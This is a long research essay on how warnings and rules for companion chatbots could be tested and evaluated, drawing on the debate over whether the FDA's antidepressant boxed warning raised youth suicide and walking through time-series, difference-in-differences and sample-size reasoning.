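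Labeling a reply as AI-written can also make it less comforting. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written replies about their emotional experiences. Participants found a reply more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written it. A regulator might welcome this effect if it led lonely people to look for human company, but those who can't find any would be left with less comfort.

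Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or written by a human. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants believed the label saying who had written the arguments, but it did not change how persuasive the arguments were.

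General notices that a chatbot may be wrong have a different weakness. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model, and tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind trust. These reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Doctors react similarly when they read the boxed warning and prescribe less to everyone.

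A more specific warning seems to work better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

None of these experiments followed people who were attached to a companion chatbot, or measured whether a reminder distressed them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that it might. Many users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so reminding them of this won't make them confide less. But an isolated person may feel lonelier when reminded that their one source of support is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that someone in despair might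 want to leave the human world to join the chatbot.

The paper makes an argument and doesn't report a trial, so it can't show how often reminders do harm. Its argument is still plausible enough that lawmakers should not assume the reminders are harmless. Users who have come to believe that the chatbot is conscious have the most to learn from a reminder, but they may decide that the company is forcing the chatbot to deny being conscious.

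### Losing a chatbot

Some warnings and restrictions will end a person's use of a chatbot. Companies have already run several uncontrolled experiments of this kind. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had lost its identity, and mourned it. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

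When another companion app, Soulmate, closed in September 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were indifferent, while others described the closure as a death. Some rebuilt their companions on another app, much as Dutch patients moved from paroxetine to citalopram. A rule that removes one product may just move its most attached users to a product with fewer safeguards.

The largest case is GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 without notice. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying users. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some of the people posting had built their work around the model and others were attached to it as a companion, and both groups resented having no choice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks'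 notice, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's popularity, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

These studies show that the grief is real for some users, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. People who didn't much mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to post about it, and anyone who felt better without it may not have noticed why. OpenAI could have found out by asking a random sample of its users the same questions before the retirement and a few months afterward.

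### Testing a warning before issuing it

The FDA could have tested how doctors would react to the boxed warning in a few weeks. It could have sent family doctors a description of a depressed 15-year-old and a drug label, with the warning on the label for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Each doctor would have said whether they would prescribe, refer or wait, and when they would next see the patient. About 400 doctors in each half would have been enough to detect a fall in prescribing from 60 to 50 per cent. Doctors don't always do what they say they would, but a large difference between the halves would have been a reason to try other wording.

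A chatbot company can test how users actually react to a reminder that the chatbot is not human. It could randomly assign consenting adult users to three equal groups that see no reminder, the reminder alone, or the reminder with an offer to help them contact a friend or a counsellor. The regulator should require the company to measure the feared reactions as well as the intended one, by asking users about loneliness and distress and finding out whether those who leave go to a friend, to another chatbot or to nobody.

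The trial would need to recruit additional isolated users and heavy users and report their results separately, because an average over all participants could hide serious distress among a few. Staff should also be ready to help participants who get worse and to stop showing them the reminder.

Even a good trial of a warning would miss the effects of news coverage, and many American parents probably heard about the boxed warning on the news before they saw a label. A regulator could therefore draft the headlines it expects, including the most alarming ones, and show them to some participants along with the warning. If parents who read "Chatbots linked to teen suicide" say they would take the phone away without discussing the warning with their child, the regulator can change the announcement before releasing it.

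## Checking whether the warning raised youth suicide

Doctors diagnosed and treated less depression after the FDA's warnings began, though the warnings may not have been the cause. Researchers still disagree about whether any young people died because of the boxed warning. Khan and colleagues attribute 5,958 deaths to it, while Stone and colleagues reply that it "did not kill American children". A national warning can't be randomized, so both sides have to argue from what happened before and after it.

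### How an interrupted time series works

Most of the studies that blame the warning use an interrupted time series, which judges a policy against the continuation of the earlier trend. In its simplest form the model is:

Rate in year t = a + (b × t) + (c × D) + [e × D × (t − T)]

Here a is the starting level and b is the yearly trend before the policy. D is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and T is the policy's first year. The change in level in that year is c, and the change in the yearly trend is e. The estimated effect in year t is therefore c + e × (t − T).

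Suppose a town's bicycle injuries fall by 2 a year, from 50 in year 1 to 32 in year 10, and the town then makes helmets compulsory. Injuries stay at 32 in year 11, then fall by 1 a year. The old trend would have given 30 in year 11, so the change in level is 2 and the change in trend is 1. By year 15 there are 28 injuries, compared with a projected 22. Over the five years, the method attributes 20 extra injuries to the helmet law, even though injuries never rose.

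That could be right, if helmets made cyclists careless. But it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law. The assumption fails if something else happened in year 11, such as a hot summer that brought out more cyclists. It also fails if the decline was ending anyway, as it had to by year 26, when the old line reaches zero. The result is more convincing if the change is abrupt, comes when the researchers predicted it, and doesn't appear in a similar group the policy didn't cover.

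### The rise of 2004

Robert Gibbons, who had opposed the box as a member of the advisory committee, published the first influential study with colleagues in 2007. According to Spielmans and colleagues, it reported that the American youth suicide rate rose by 14 per cent between 2003 and 2004. This was the largest single-year change since the government began collecting the figures systematically in 1979. Gibbons and colleagues linked the rise to falling prescriptions but did no statistical analysis of the American data.

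Critics objected mainly to the timing. Stone and colleagues point out that the paper compared two graphs covering different periods. Suicides rose in 2004, but prescriptions did not fall until 2005. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, add that youth suicide fell in 2005. Spielmans and colleagues note that the FDA did not order the boxed warning until October 2004, so it can hardly explain a rise across the whole year.

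These objections are strong against the claim that the boxed warning caused the rise in youth suicide, but weaker against the claim that the whole series of warnings caused it, because in some datasets treatment was already falling by early 2004.

Prescriptions for children under 15 had fallen by about 17 per cent between 2003 and 2005. From this, Gibbons and colleagues also forecast 44 more suicides in that age group in 2005 than in 2003, a rise of 18 per cent. The forecast was more accurate than Spielmans and colleagues suggest when they call it wrong. In the table that Stone and colleagues published in 2026, the 2005 suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds was 23 per cent higher than in 2003 for girls and 8 per cent higher for boys.

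The letters printed with Jureidini (2007) include a bolder forecast by Gibbons and colleagues, who expected 3,040 more suicides in a year if extending the warning to young adults cut all SSRI prescriptions by 20 per cent. The forecast was never properly tested, because antidepressant use did not drop abruptly again after the extension.

The paper's Dutch evidence is weaker. As prescriptions fell in the Netherlands, youth suicides rose by about half, from 34 in 2003 to 51 in 2005, and there were 48 in 2006. With counts this small, a gap as large as the one between 2003 and 2005 would arise by chance about one time in fifteen even if the underlying risk had not changed.

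The American numbers are much larger, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise in 2004. About 1,800 Americans aged 10 to 19 were dying by suicide each year, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 120 from one year to the next. The 14 per cent rise in 2004 meant about 250 more deaths. It probably had a real cause, but the pattern doesn't fit the undertreatment theory. Diagnoses of depression fell about as far among boys as among girls, yet the suicide rate rose by 75 per cent among girls aged 10 to 14 and 32 per cent among girls aged 15 to 19. It rose by only 9 per cent among boys aged 15 to 19 and fell slightly among younger boys.

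### Poisonings in 11 health plans

Lu and colleagues (2014) looked for a rise in suicide attempts, which are much more common than suicides. In 11 health plans, they followed about 1.1 million adolescents aged 10 to 17, 1.4 million young adults aged 18 to 29 and 5 million older adults. They compared 2005 onwards with the trend up to September 2003, leaving out the five quarters in between, when the FDA was issuing its warnings.

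The health plans did not reliably record whether an injury was deliberate, so Lu and colleagues used a proxy, hospital or emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers. By the last quarter of 2006, these poisonings were 22 per cent above the projection among adolescents (95 per cent interval 5 to 38) and 34 per cent above it among young adults (27 to 40). The rise among older adults was 5 per cent and not significant. There were about 77 extra poisonings that quarter among 2.5 million young people.

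Lu and colleagues justified the proxy by citing a validation study co-written by Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who thought the proxy was the wrong measure. According to Spielmans and colleagues, Barber and Miller objected that it captured only about 40 per cent of suicide attempts and that about a third of the American poisonings it counted were not attempts. Lu and colleagues had put the share that were attempts at 80 per cent, but that figure came from British Columbia, and the American figure was 67 per cent.

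Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, answered with data from three of their own health systems. In those systems, the proxy captured 30 to 60 per cent of suicide attempts, and 62 to 80 per cent of the adolescent poisonings were attempts. They argued that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not create a false one.

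That is true only if the proxy's errors stay the same over time. Suppose a region has 1,000 suicide attempts a year, 400 of them poisonings with psychotropic drugs. It also has 200 psychotropic drug poisonings that are accidents or recreational overdoses, so the proxy total is 600. If those 200 rise to 330, the total rises to 730, an increase of 22 per cent with no change in attempts. Mark Olfson suggested something like this at the time, telling Psychiatric News that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had increased substantially, so the rise might reflect drug misuse.

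Other results in the study also raise doubts. Antidepressant use fell further below the projection among adolescent girls (35 per cent) than among boys (26 per cent), but poisonings rose by a non-significant 2 per cent among girls and doubled among boys. If untreated depression had caused the poisonings, they should have risen at least as much among girls. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with poisonings by any drug, the rise among adolescents shrank to 14 per cent but remained significant, and the rise among young adults disappeared.

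Barber, Miller and Deborah Azrael then checked five national data sources and wrote that "attempts did not increase," in a response that the blog 1boringoldman reprinted. Lu, Simon and Soumerai replied that emergency visits for self-harm among 10- to 17-year-olds seemed to spike in 2004 and 2005, but acknowledged that they could not draw a definite conclusion without a longer baseline. Mad in America says that intentional drug poisonings fell after the boxed warning.

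Spielmans and colleagues, who are among the critics, find it illogical that fewer antidepressant prescriptions would lead to more overdoses, since people would have fewer pills to take. This objection is poor because a teenager who never gets an antidepressant can still overdose on other drugs, such as a parent's tranquillisers.

Completed suicides did not change in any age group, a result the study's critics emphasize. But the adolescent sample had only about three to nine suicides a quarter, so a rise of 14 per cent would have added about three deaths a year, far too few to detect. The study is therefore weak evidence that attempts rose and almost no evidence about deaths.

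### Where the figure of 5,958 comes from

Using national death certificates avoids both the proxy and the small numbers. *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lu, Penfold and colleagues, 2020) fitted a line to the suicide rates from 1990 to 2002, left out 2003 and 2004, and compared the rates from 2005 to 2017 with an extension of that line. The table shows the rates per 100,000.

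| Age | 1990 | 2002 | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 20 to 24 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.0 |

They estimated that the suicide rate immediately jumped by 0.49 per 100,000 among adolescents (interval 0.12 to 0.86) and 2.07 among young adults (1.04 to 3.10), and that the gap between actual and projected rates then widened. From 2005 to 2010, that gap added up to 2,365 extra deaths among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults, or 5,958 in all. They stopped at 2010 because a projection becomes less reliable the further it runs.

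As with the bicycle injuries, most of these deaths depend on the projection. The young adult rate was almost the same in 2005 as in 2002, a difference of about 20 deaths. The model estimates more than 400 extra deaths that year because it projected that the rate would fall to about 10.3. For adolescents, the rise in the rate from 2002 to 2005 amounts to about 90 deaths, while the model estimates about 220 extra deaths.

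Nobody knows whether the decline of the 1990s would have continued. If the adolescent rate had kept falling by 0.18 a year, as the model assumes, it would have reached zero in the mid-2020s. (The paper gives the young adults' slope as −0.36 a year with an interval from −0.34 to −0.28. An estimate can't lie outside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.) The count of deaths among young adults also begins in 2005, two years before the box mentioned them. The earlier warnings may have already reduced treatment for adults, as Lu and colleagues could argue, but in that case the box's wording about young adults did not cause the deaths of 2005 and 2006.

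As a check, the researchers looked at deaths from accidental injuries, which kept declining after the warnings. This makes it less likely that the death records were faulty or that life had become more dangerous for young people in general. The check can't rule out a cause that affects suicide but not accidental deaths.

News reports did not distinguish a rising rate from one that was higher than projected. Adolescent suicide deaths fell for two years after the first boxed warning, but Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020) reported that suicide deaths "began to climb" almost immediately after it.

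### Letting the data choose the date

In an interrupted time series analysis, researchers choose the date at which to test for a break. Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, instead applied several changepoint methods to American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019. These methods search a series for the years when its level or trend changed.

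None of the methods found a harmful change at the time of the warnings. In the main analysis, the adolescent suicide rate stopped falling and began to rise in 2007, more than two years after the FDA ordered the box. The young adult rate had already begun rising in 2001. This seriously weakens the estimate of 3,593 deaths, which assumes that the young adult rate would have kept falling until 2010.

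The result for adolescents is less decisive. The same analysis found another break in 2002, and the dates are imprecise enough that a supporter of Khan might attribute it to the 2003 warnings. Annual suicide rates are also noisy, and Plöderl and Hengartner acknowledge that they can't rule out a harmful effect too small to see. A jump of 0.49 per 100,000 might be hard to pick out, but it would mean about 210 more adolescent deaths a year.

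Spielmans and Parry (2021) criticized the 2020 study in their letter *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, arguing that treatment had not fallen by much and had soon recovered. They cited a strong correlation between antidepressant use and suicide attempts among adolescents from 2004 to 2016, but noted that such correlations can't establish cause.

In *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"*, Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues (2021) replied that studies that don't show the trend before a policy are nearly worthless for judging it. They are right that a correlation beginning in 2004 can't show what changed in 2004. But their defence also depends on a ranking of research designs that rates an interrupted time series as strong if it has a comparison group and only "intermediate" if it doesn't. The 2014 study used older adults as a comparison group, but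 the 2020 study, which produced the death toll, made no formal comparison with another age group, so it is intermediate by their own ranking.

The 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues, which concluded that poisonings and suicides rose after the warnings, adds less evidence than its count of 11 studies suggests. One of the 11 is the 2014 poisoning study, which Soumerai and Lu co-wrote. Because the review selected studies by their research design, they also share the assumption that no other event in 2004 changed both the use of health care and the suicide rate. If one did, it would bias all of their results in the same direction. Mad in America also complains that the results change with the years and the intervention date that researchers choose.

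Khan and colleagues (2026) made no new estimate. They repeat the 2020 study's figures for 2005 to 2010, which were 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. Lu and colleagues had written that the warnings "may have caused" the adolescent deaths, but Khan and colleagues call the excess deaths "a national tragedy" without that qualification. Their article also includes graphs that run to 2021, when the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds was about three times its level in 2001 to 2005. According to a note under the graph for that age group, the rate fell significantly until 2007 and rose only afterwards.

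### How the starting year changes the answer

Stone and colleagues cite the fall in suicide rates after 2004 as evidence against Khan. They report that between early 2005, when the boxed warning appeared, and the end of 2007, rates fell by 46 per cent among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30 per cent among girls aged 15 to 19. Rates for boys in the same age groups fell by 29 and 13 per cent. These percentages compare 2007 with 2004, the year of the spike.

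The first two columns of figures below compare 2007 with two starting years. The last column compares the 2005–2007 average with the 2001–2003 average. All figures come from the rates that Stone and colleagues published.

| Group | 2004 to 2007 | 2003 to 2007 | 2001–2003 to 2005–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 10 to 14 | −46% | −5% | +1% |
| Girls 15 to 19 | −30% | −8% | +7% |
| Boys 10 to 14 | −29% | −30% | −18% |
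| Boys 15 to 19 | −13% | −5% | −7% |

The 46 per cent fall among younger girls almost vanishes if the comparison starts in 2003 instead of 2004, because their 2003 rate was only 57 per cent of their 2004 rate. The fall among younger boys is about 30 per cent from either year. Stone and colleagues warn that yearly changes in the 10-to-14 group are statistically unreliable because suicide is so rare at that age, which is a good reason not to rely on the 46 per cent figure.

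The three-year averages are the fairest of these comparisons, though they cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. On that measure, boys' rates fell after the warnings and girls' rates stayed level or rose a little. These numbers would be compatible with Khan and colleagues saying that girls' rates should have kept falling too, and with Stone and colleagues saying that nothing here resembles an epidemic.

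The answer also depends on when researchers think the warning happened.

| Date given to the warning | Last year before | First year after | Result for adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003, the advisory to doctors | 2003 | 2004 | A sharp rise, then a fall until 2007 |
| October 2004, the order for the box | 2004 | 2005 | A fall until 2007 |
| 2005, the box on labels, with 2003 and 2004 left out | 2002 | 2005 | Rates above the line projected from the 1990s |

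Which of these dates is right depends on the question. A test of whether the whole controversy harmed young people should start in October 2003, when the advisory and the alarming news stories could first have affected treatment, while a test of the box itself should start a year or more later. Khan and colleagues want the FDA to remove the box, so they need evidence that the box did harm. But the 2004 spike, the most striking rise near the warnings, came almost entirely before the FDA ordered the box.

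### Older adults and other countries

A comparison group would help separate the warning's effect from everything else that happened in those years, but researchers have not found a clean one. Khan and colleagues use people aged 55 and over, whom the warning did not cover, and say that suicide rates rose much less in this group than among young people. Stone and colleagues reply that the rates for men aged 55 to 64 and women aged 55 to 74 were 25 to 44 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2001.

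In 2020, Lu and colleagues chose not to use older people as a formal control group, partly because older people's depression care had also declined after the warnings. If that care did decline, the warnings might also have raised suicides among older people, and comparing them with the young would hide some of the harm to the young. But by Stone's account, prescribing rose among people over 55 while it fell at younger ages, and suicides increased most in that older group between 2004 and 2007, which is the opposite of what the undertreatment theory predicts. The suicide rate rose by about 20 per cent among women aged 55 to 64 and about 10 per cent among men.

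Evidence from other countries is also unclear. Australia asked for new wording in its leaflets in 2005 but did not require a boxed warning. Whitely and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2018 the dispensing of antidepressants to young Australians rose by about 66 per cent per person and their suicide rate by about 49 per cent. They consider this more consistent with the drugs causing suicides than preventing them. But an increase in depression could raise both prescribing and suicide, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate any one cause. Their study has much the same weakness as the Gibbons study they criticise. It does show that youth suicide can rise steeply in a country that has no boxed warning and prescribes plenty of antidepressants.

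Stone and colleagues point to the European Union, which advised against most antidepressants for depressed under-18s. They argue that if discouraging the drugs caused suicides, Europe should have done worse than the United States, yet suicide among 15- to 19-year-olds in the EU declined from 2011 to 2022. Those figures begin six years after the European restrictions, so they provide little evidence about what happened when the restrictions began.

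Another study found that suicides rose significantly in the Canadian province of Manitoba after the warnings. Spielmans and colleagues reply that a disproportionate number of the young people who died were Aboriginal, a group they think had seldom taken antidepressants before the warnings. If that is right, the people who lost treatment and the people who died were mostly different people. National rates can't rule out the same possibility in the United States.

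### Could lost treatment have caused so many deaths?

The fall in treatment is fairly well established, but the case against the warning also requires that this fall caused deaths on the scale that Khan and colleagues describe.

The estimate of 2,365 adolescent deaths over six years works out to about 390 a year. The 2014 study put the shortfall in antidepressant use at 0.7 per cent of adolescents, or about 300,000 people nationally. If the missing prescriptions explain all the deaths, the drugs would have to save about 1.3 lives a year for every 1,000 adolescents who take them. That is about 30 times the average adolescent's total annual risk of suicide. Depressed teenagers are at much higher risk than average, but the effect still seems far too large, especially for drugs that increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in trials.

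Soumerai and colleagues can reply that young people lost diagnoses and therapy as well as pills. If three times as many lost some kind of care, that care would need to prevent deaths at only ten times the average risk. This is less far-fetched, but the warnings would still need to have kept the teenagers most at risk away from care, and some studies suggest that they mostly deterred the less severely ill.

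Stone and colleagues argue that the warning could have affected few suicides. About 30 per cent of people who die by suicide have had contact with mental health services in the previous year, and more than a third have had no health care of any kind. This limits how many deaths a doctor's prescribing could have prevented, but it only partly answers Khan, because if frightening headlines persuaded parents not to take their son to a doctor, he would be among those with no contact.

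The warning is a much poorer explanation for the long rise in youth suicide that followed. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, and the steepest rise in suicide among girls began in 2013 or 2014. After 2018, the suicide rate among boys aged 10 to 14 fell by about a third, while the rate among girls of that age stayed high. Stone and colleagues report that prescribing followed similar paths in both sexes, so it can't explain this difference. Lu and colleagues also say that the increase after 2012 is hard to attribute to one policy.

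In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Khan and colleagues stood by their article and discussed the barriers they think the boxed warning puts between patients and care. Those barriers may be real and worth removing. But a child can suffer from untreated depression without dying of it, and the evidence that the warnings reduced treatment is much better than the evidence that they caused thousands of deaths. The warnings and the publicity may have contributed to some deaths in 2004 or soon afterwards, and may also have prevented some by keeping young people off drugs that would have harmed them. The national figures can't show which effect was larger.

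### Records that could still separate the two accounts

Death certificates record the month of death, so researchers could examine the 2004 spike month by month. If publicity and undertreatment caused it, suicides should have risen in the months after the October 2003 advisory, or after the hearing and the ordinary warning of early 2004. A rise that began before October 2003 would suggest another cause.

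Comparing places would be more informative. Prescribing probably fell further where children depended on family doctors than where they could see a psychiatrist, so if losing treatment caused suicides, they should have risen more in those places. But the difference would be hard to detect. Suppose the warnings caused 210 adolescent deaths a year, and prescribing fell twice as far in one half of the country as in the other. The half with the larger fall would have about 70 more of those deaths a year, or 210 more over three years. If we compared the three years before the warnings with the three years after, chance alone would typically make the change in suicides differ by about 100 between the halves. We might just be able to detect an effect of that size, but we would probably miss a smaller one.

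The best evidence would come from linking individual suicides to medical records. Researchers could compare young people who died between 2004 and 2007 with those who died between 2000 and 2003. If Khan's account is right, more of the later group should have seen a doctor about depression and left without treatment, or never seen one about symptoms their families had noticed. If untreated depression was no more common in the later group, his account would be hard to defend. Toxicology results would help show who was taking antidepressants. In one Swedish study, 12 per cent of the young people who died by suicide tested positive for an antidepressant, compared with 39 per cent in another study, of women aged 15 to 24 who died between 2009 and 2013.

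Some of the old records may no longer exist, and they never included the families who avoided doctors altogether. A survey in 2004 could have found those families much more easily than one now, by asking parents what they had heard about antidepressants and whether it had stopped them from seeking help.

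## Planning the evaluation of an AI rule before it takes effect

The FDA had no plan for evaluating the boxed warning, so researchers have had to work out its effects from insurance claims and death certificates.

A legislature writing a rule on companion chatbots can prepare better. Suppose a state is about to require chatbots to stop any role-play and offer to connect the user to a human counsellor when a user under 18 shows signs of planning suicide. What should the state arrange before the rule takes effect?

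### The causal path and the outcomes

The plan should first describe how the rule is supposed to work. The company's software has to recognise the danger, the chatbot has to offer a counsellor, the teenager has to accept, and the counsellor has to help. If suicide attempts don't fall, lawmakers will need to know whether the counsellors didn't help or hardly any teenagers reached one.

The plan should also list the ways the rule could backfire. Its opponents will usually have named them already, as they had in 2004.

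| Step or side effect | Measure | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises danger | Share of dangerous conversations, as judged by blinded raters, that it flags | Company logs |
| Teenagers accept the offer | Completed calls per 1,000 offers | Company logs and the counselling service |
| The counsellor helps | Distress a week later, and hospital treatment for self-harm | Surveys and hospital records |
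| Teenagers start hiding their distress | Suicidal thoughts that they report in a survey but kept from the chatbot | Surveys |
| Teenagers move to a less careful chatbot | Use of other products | Surveys and phone tracking |
| The chatbot avoids all sad subjects | Share of harmless sad messages that it refuses to discuss | Scripted test conversations |

Australia drew up a plan like this for its social media age limit. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok and Instagram have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes how reducing the number of accounts is expected to reduce exposure to harm and then improve mental health. It also states the assumptions behind this, chiefly that platforms will check ages effectively, and lists side effects to watch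 for, such as isolation and moves to less regulated platforms.

Measuring the path proved useful within three months. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account had fallen from 52 to 42 per cent, but the share using at least one restricted platform had only fallen from about 86 to 81 per cent. About half of the children who still had accounts said that the platform had not checked their age. Because most children were still using restricted platforms, an evaluation that measured only mental health would have found little change, and might have been taken as evidence that keeping children off social media does them no good.

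eSafety also found a possible side effect. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from about one in four to one in three. There was no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, as Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported.

### The start date and the baseline

The apparent effect of the antidepressant warning depends on which date researchers treat as its start. A chatbot rule should therefore have one legal start date, and the main analysis should use it. Companies will comply early or late, so each one should record the day it switched on the feature the rule requires.

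The baseline has to be measured before that date. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025. The survey received ethics approval only a month before the age limit began, although Parliament had passed the law a year earlier. A large enough random sample would have taken too long to recruit and cost too much, so many families came from commercial survey panels. A single survey also can't show whether habits were already changing, and some families may have changed theirs early because the law was in the news.

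Companies' reports on crisis referrals will give California no baseline. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, each report covers the preceding calendar year, so the first will describe 2026, when SB 243 was already in force.

A baseline also loses value as people leave the study. eSafety expects about half of its families to drop out at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 for the last one. Replacing them may be difficult, because researchers often recruit teenagers through social media. *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* (O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok, 2026) warns that the age limit is likely to disrupt this for 13- to 15-year-olds. An age limit on companion chatbots could likewise make heavy users harder to recruit, since the easiest place to find them is the chatbot itself, so evaluators should recruit them while they still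 have access.

### Comparing the change in two places

Comparing one state before and after a rule mixes the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that year. *Difference-in-differences* removes some of those other effects by subtracting the change over the same period in a place without the rule.

Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fall from 400 to 380 per 100,000 young people in a state with the new rule, and from 350 to 340 in a neighbouring state without it. The estimated effect is:

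(380 − 400) − (340 − 350) = −10

The method assumes that without the rule, visits in the two states would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. If visits in the first state had already been falling by 10 a year more than in the neighbouring state, the rule may have done nothing. Evaluators can check whether visits in the two states moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

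Researchers have already used this method on an AI restriction. On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the block. A temporary measure is especially informative because any effect it had should reverse when the measure ends.

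The block was a weak test, however, because people got around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but short-lived fall in output, and attributes the recovery to users finding other ways to reach ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared Italy with a statistical estimate of what would have happened there without the block. Searches for VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 percentage points (presumably on an index of search interest) on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. These studies concern work and circumvention, so they can't show whether anyone who confided in ChatGPT felt better or worse without it.

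### State laws with different start dates

Under a staggered introduction, a rule starts in different places at different times, and the later places can serve as the comparison until the rule starts there. A state that has passed a law but not yet started it is often a better comparison than one that never sought such a law.

Twelve American states, for example, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*), and Nebraska's starts on 1 July (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In early December 2026, researchers therefore have less than a month to collect a baseline in Oregon and Washington,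 and almost seven months in Nebraska.

The biggest threat to such a study is that companies may run the same chatbot in every state. If a company applies Oregon's requirements everywhere, teenagers in Nebraska get the same protection on the same day, and the comparison will show no difference even if the protection saved lives in both states. Evaluators therefore need each company's record of what it changed, where and when.

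Effects that grow over time cause another error. Suppose every state's law reduces self-harm visits by 5 per 100,000 in its first year and by another 5 in its second. If evaluators compare Nebraska's first year with California's second, visits fall by 5 per 100,000 in both states, and Nebraska's law appears to have no effect. They should compare Nebraska only with states whose laws have not yet taken effect.

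A legislature could avoid much of this by staggering the rule within the state. It could require companies to switch on the counsellor feature first for users born in odd-numbered months, and six months later for everyone else. Birth month is almost unrelated to a teenager's mental health, so this would be close to a randomised trial.

Company age limits are harder to study by comparing places, because a company can impose a limit everywhere at once. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, the natural comparison was between users just under and just over 18. The company could have asked both groups the same questions before and after the change. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because many users give false ages and turning 18 changes other things in a person's life.

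### Outcomes the rule should not affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the rule should not change but that other causes might. For the counsellor rule, a negative control could be teenagers' hospital visits for broken arms. If those fall as much as visits for self-harm, teenagers are probably going to hospital less, or the hospitals have changed how they keep records.

The control has to be subject to the same error that evaluators are worried about. Accidental deaths were a weak check on the antidepressant study of 2020 because they didn't meet this requirement. Self-harm among teenagers who have never used a companion chatbot would be a better control here, because these teenagers share the same schools, economy and social media as those who have. It would still be imperfect, since some of them may start using chatbots later, and they may have been happier than users to begin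 with.

Evaluators can also run the same analysis as if the rule had started a year earlier. If they find an "effect" before the rule existed, something is wrong with the method.

### How many cases the study needs

Suppose a state has 5 million young people, of whom 7 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. The state should expect 350 such deaths a year, and the rule would prevent 35 of them if it cut the number by 10 per cent.

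The count also varies by chance from year to year. For rare, separate events, the standard deviation of a count, the usual measure of this variation, is about the square root of the count. For the difference between two years, it is √(350 + 350), or about 26. A fall of 35 is 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone produces a change at least that large, up or down, nearly one time in five. One state therefore can't detect the effect in a year.

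An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate for evaluators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table shows what is needed to reach that threshold, assuming that hospitals treat 50 times as many young people for self-harm as die by suicide.

| Data before and after the rule | Cases expected before | 10% change in the true outcome | Standard deviation | Effect in standard deviations |
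|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides, one state, one year each | 350 | 35 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Suicides, one state, five years each | 1,750 | 175 | 59 | 3.0 |
| Suicides, five states, one year each | 1,750 | 175 | 59 | 3.0 |
| Suicides, three states, three years each, with three comparison states | 3,150 | 315 | 112 | 2.8 |
| Hospital-treated self-harm, one state, one year each | 17,500 | 1,750 | 187 | 9.4 |
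| The same, counted by a proxy | 10,500 | 700 | 145 | 4.8 |

Adding years to the study is easy but gives other things more time to change, and a chatbot may go through several models in five years. Comparison states make the result more believable, but their outcomes also vary by chance, so the study needs about twice as many years or about twice as many states with the rule.

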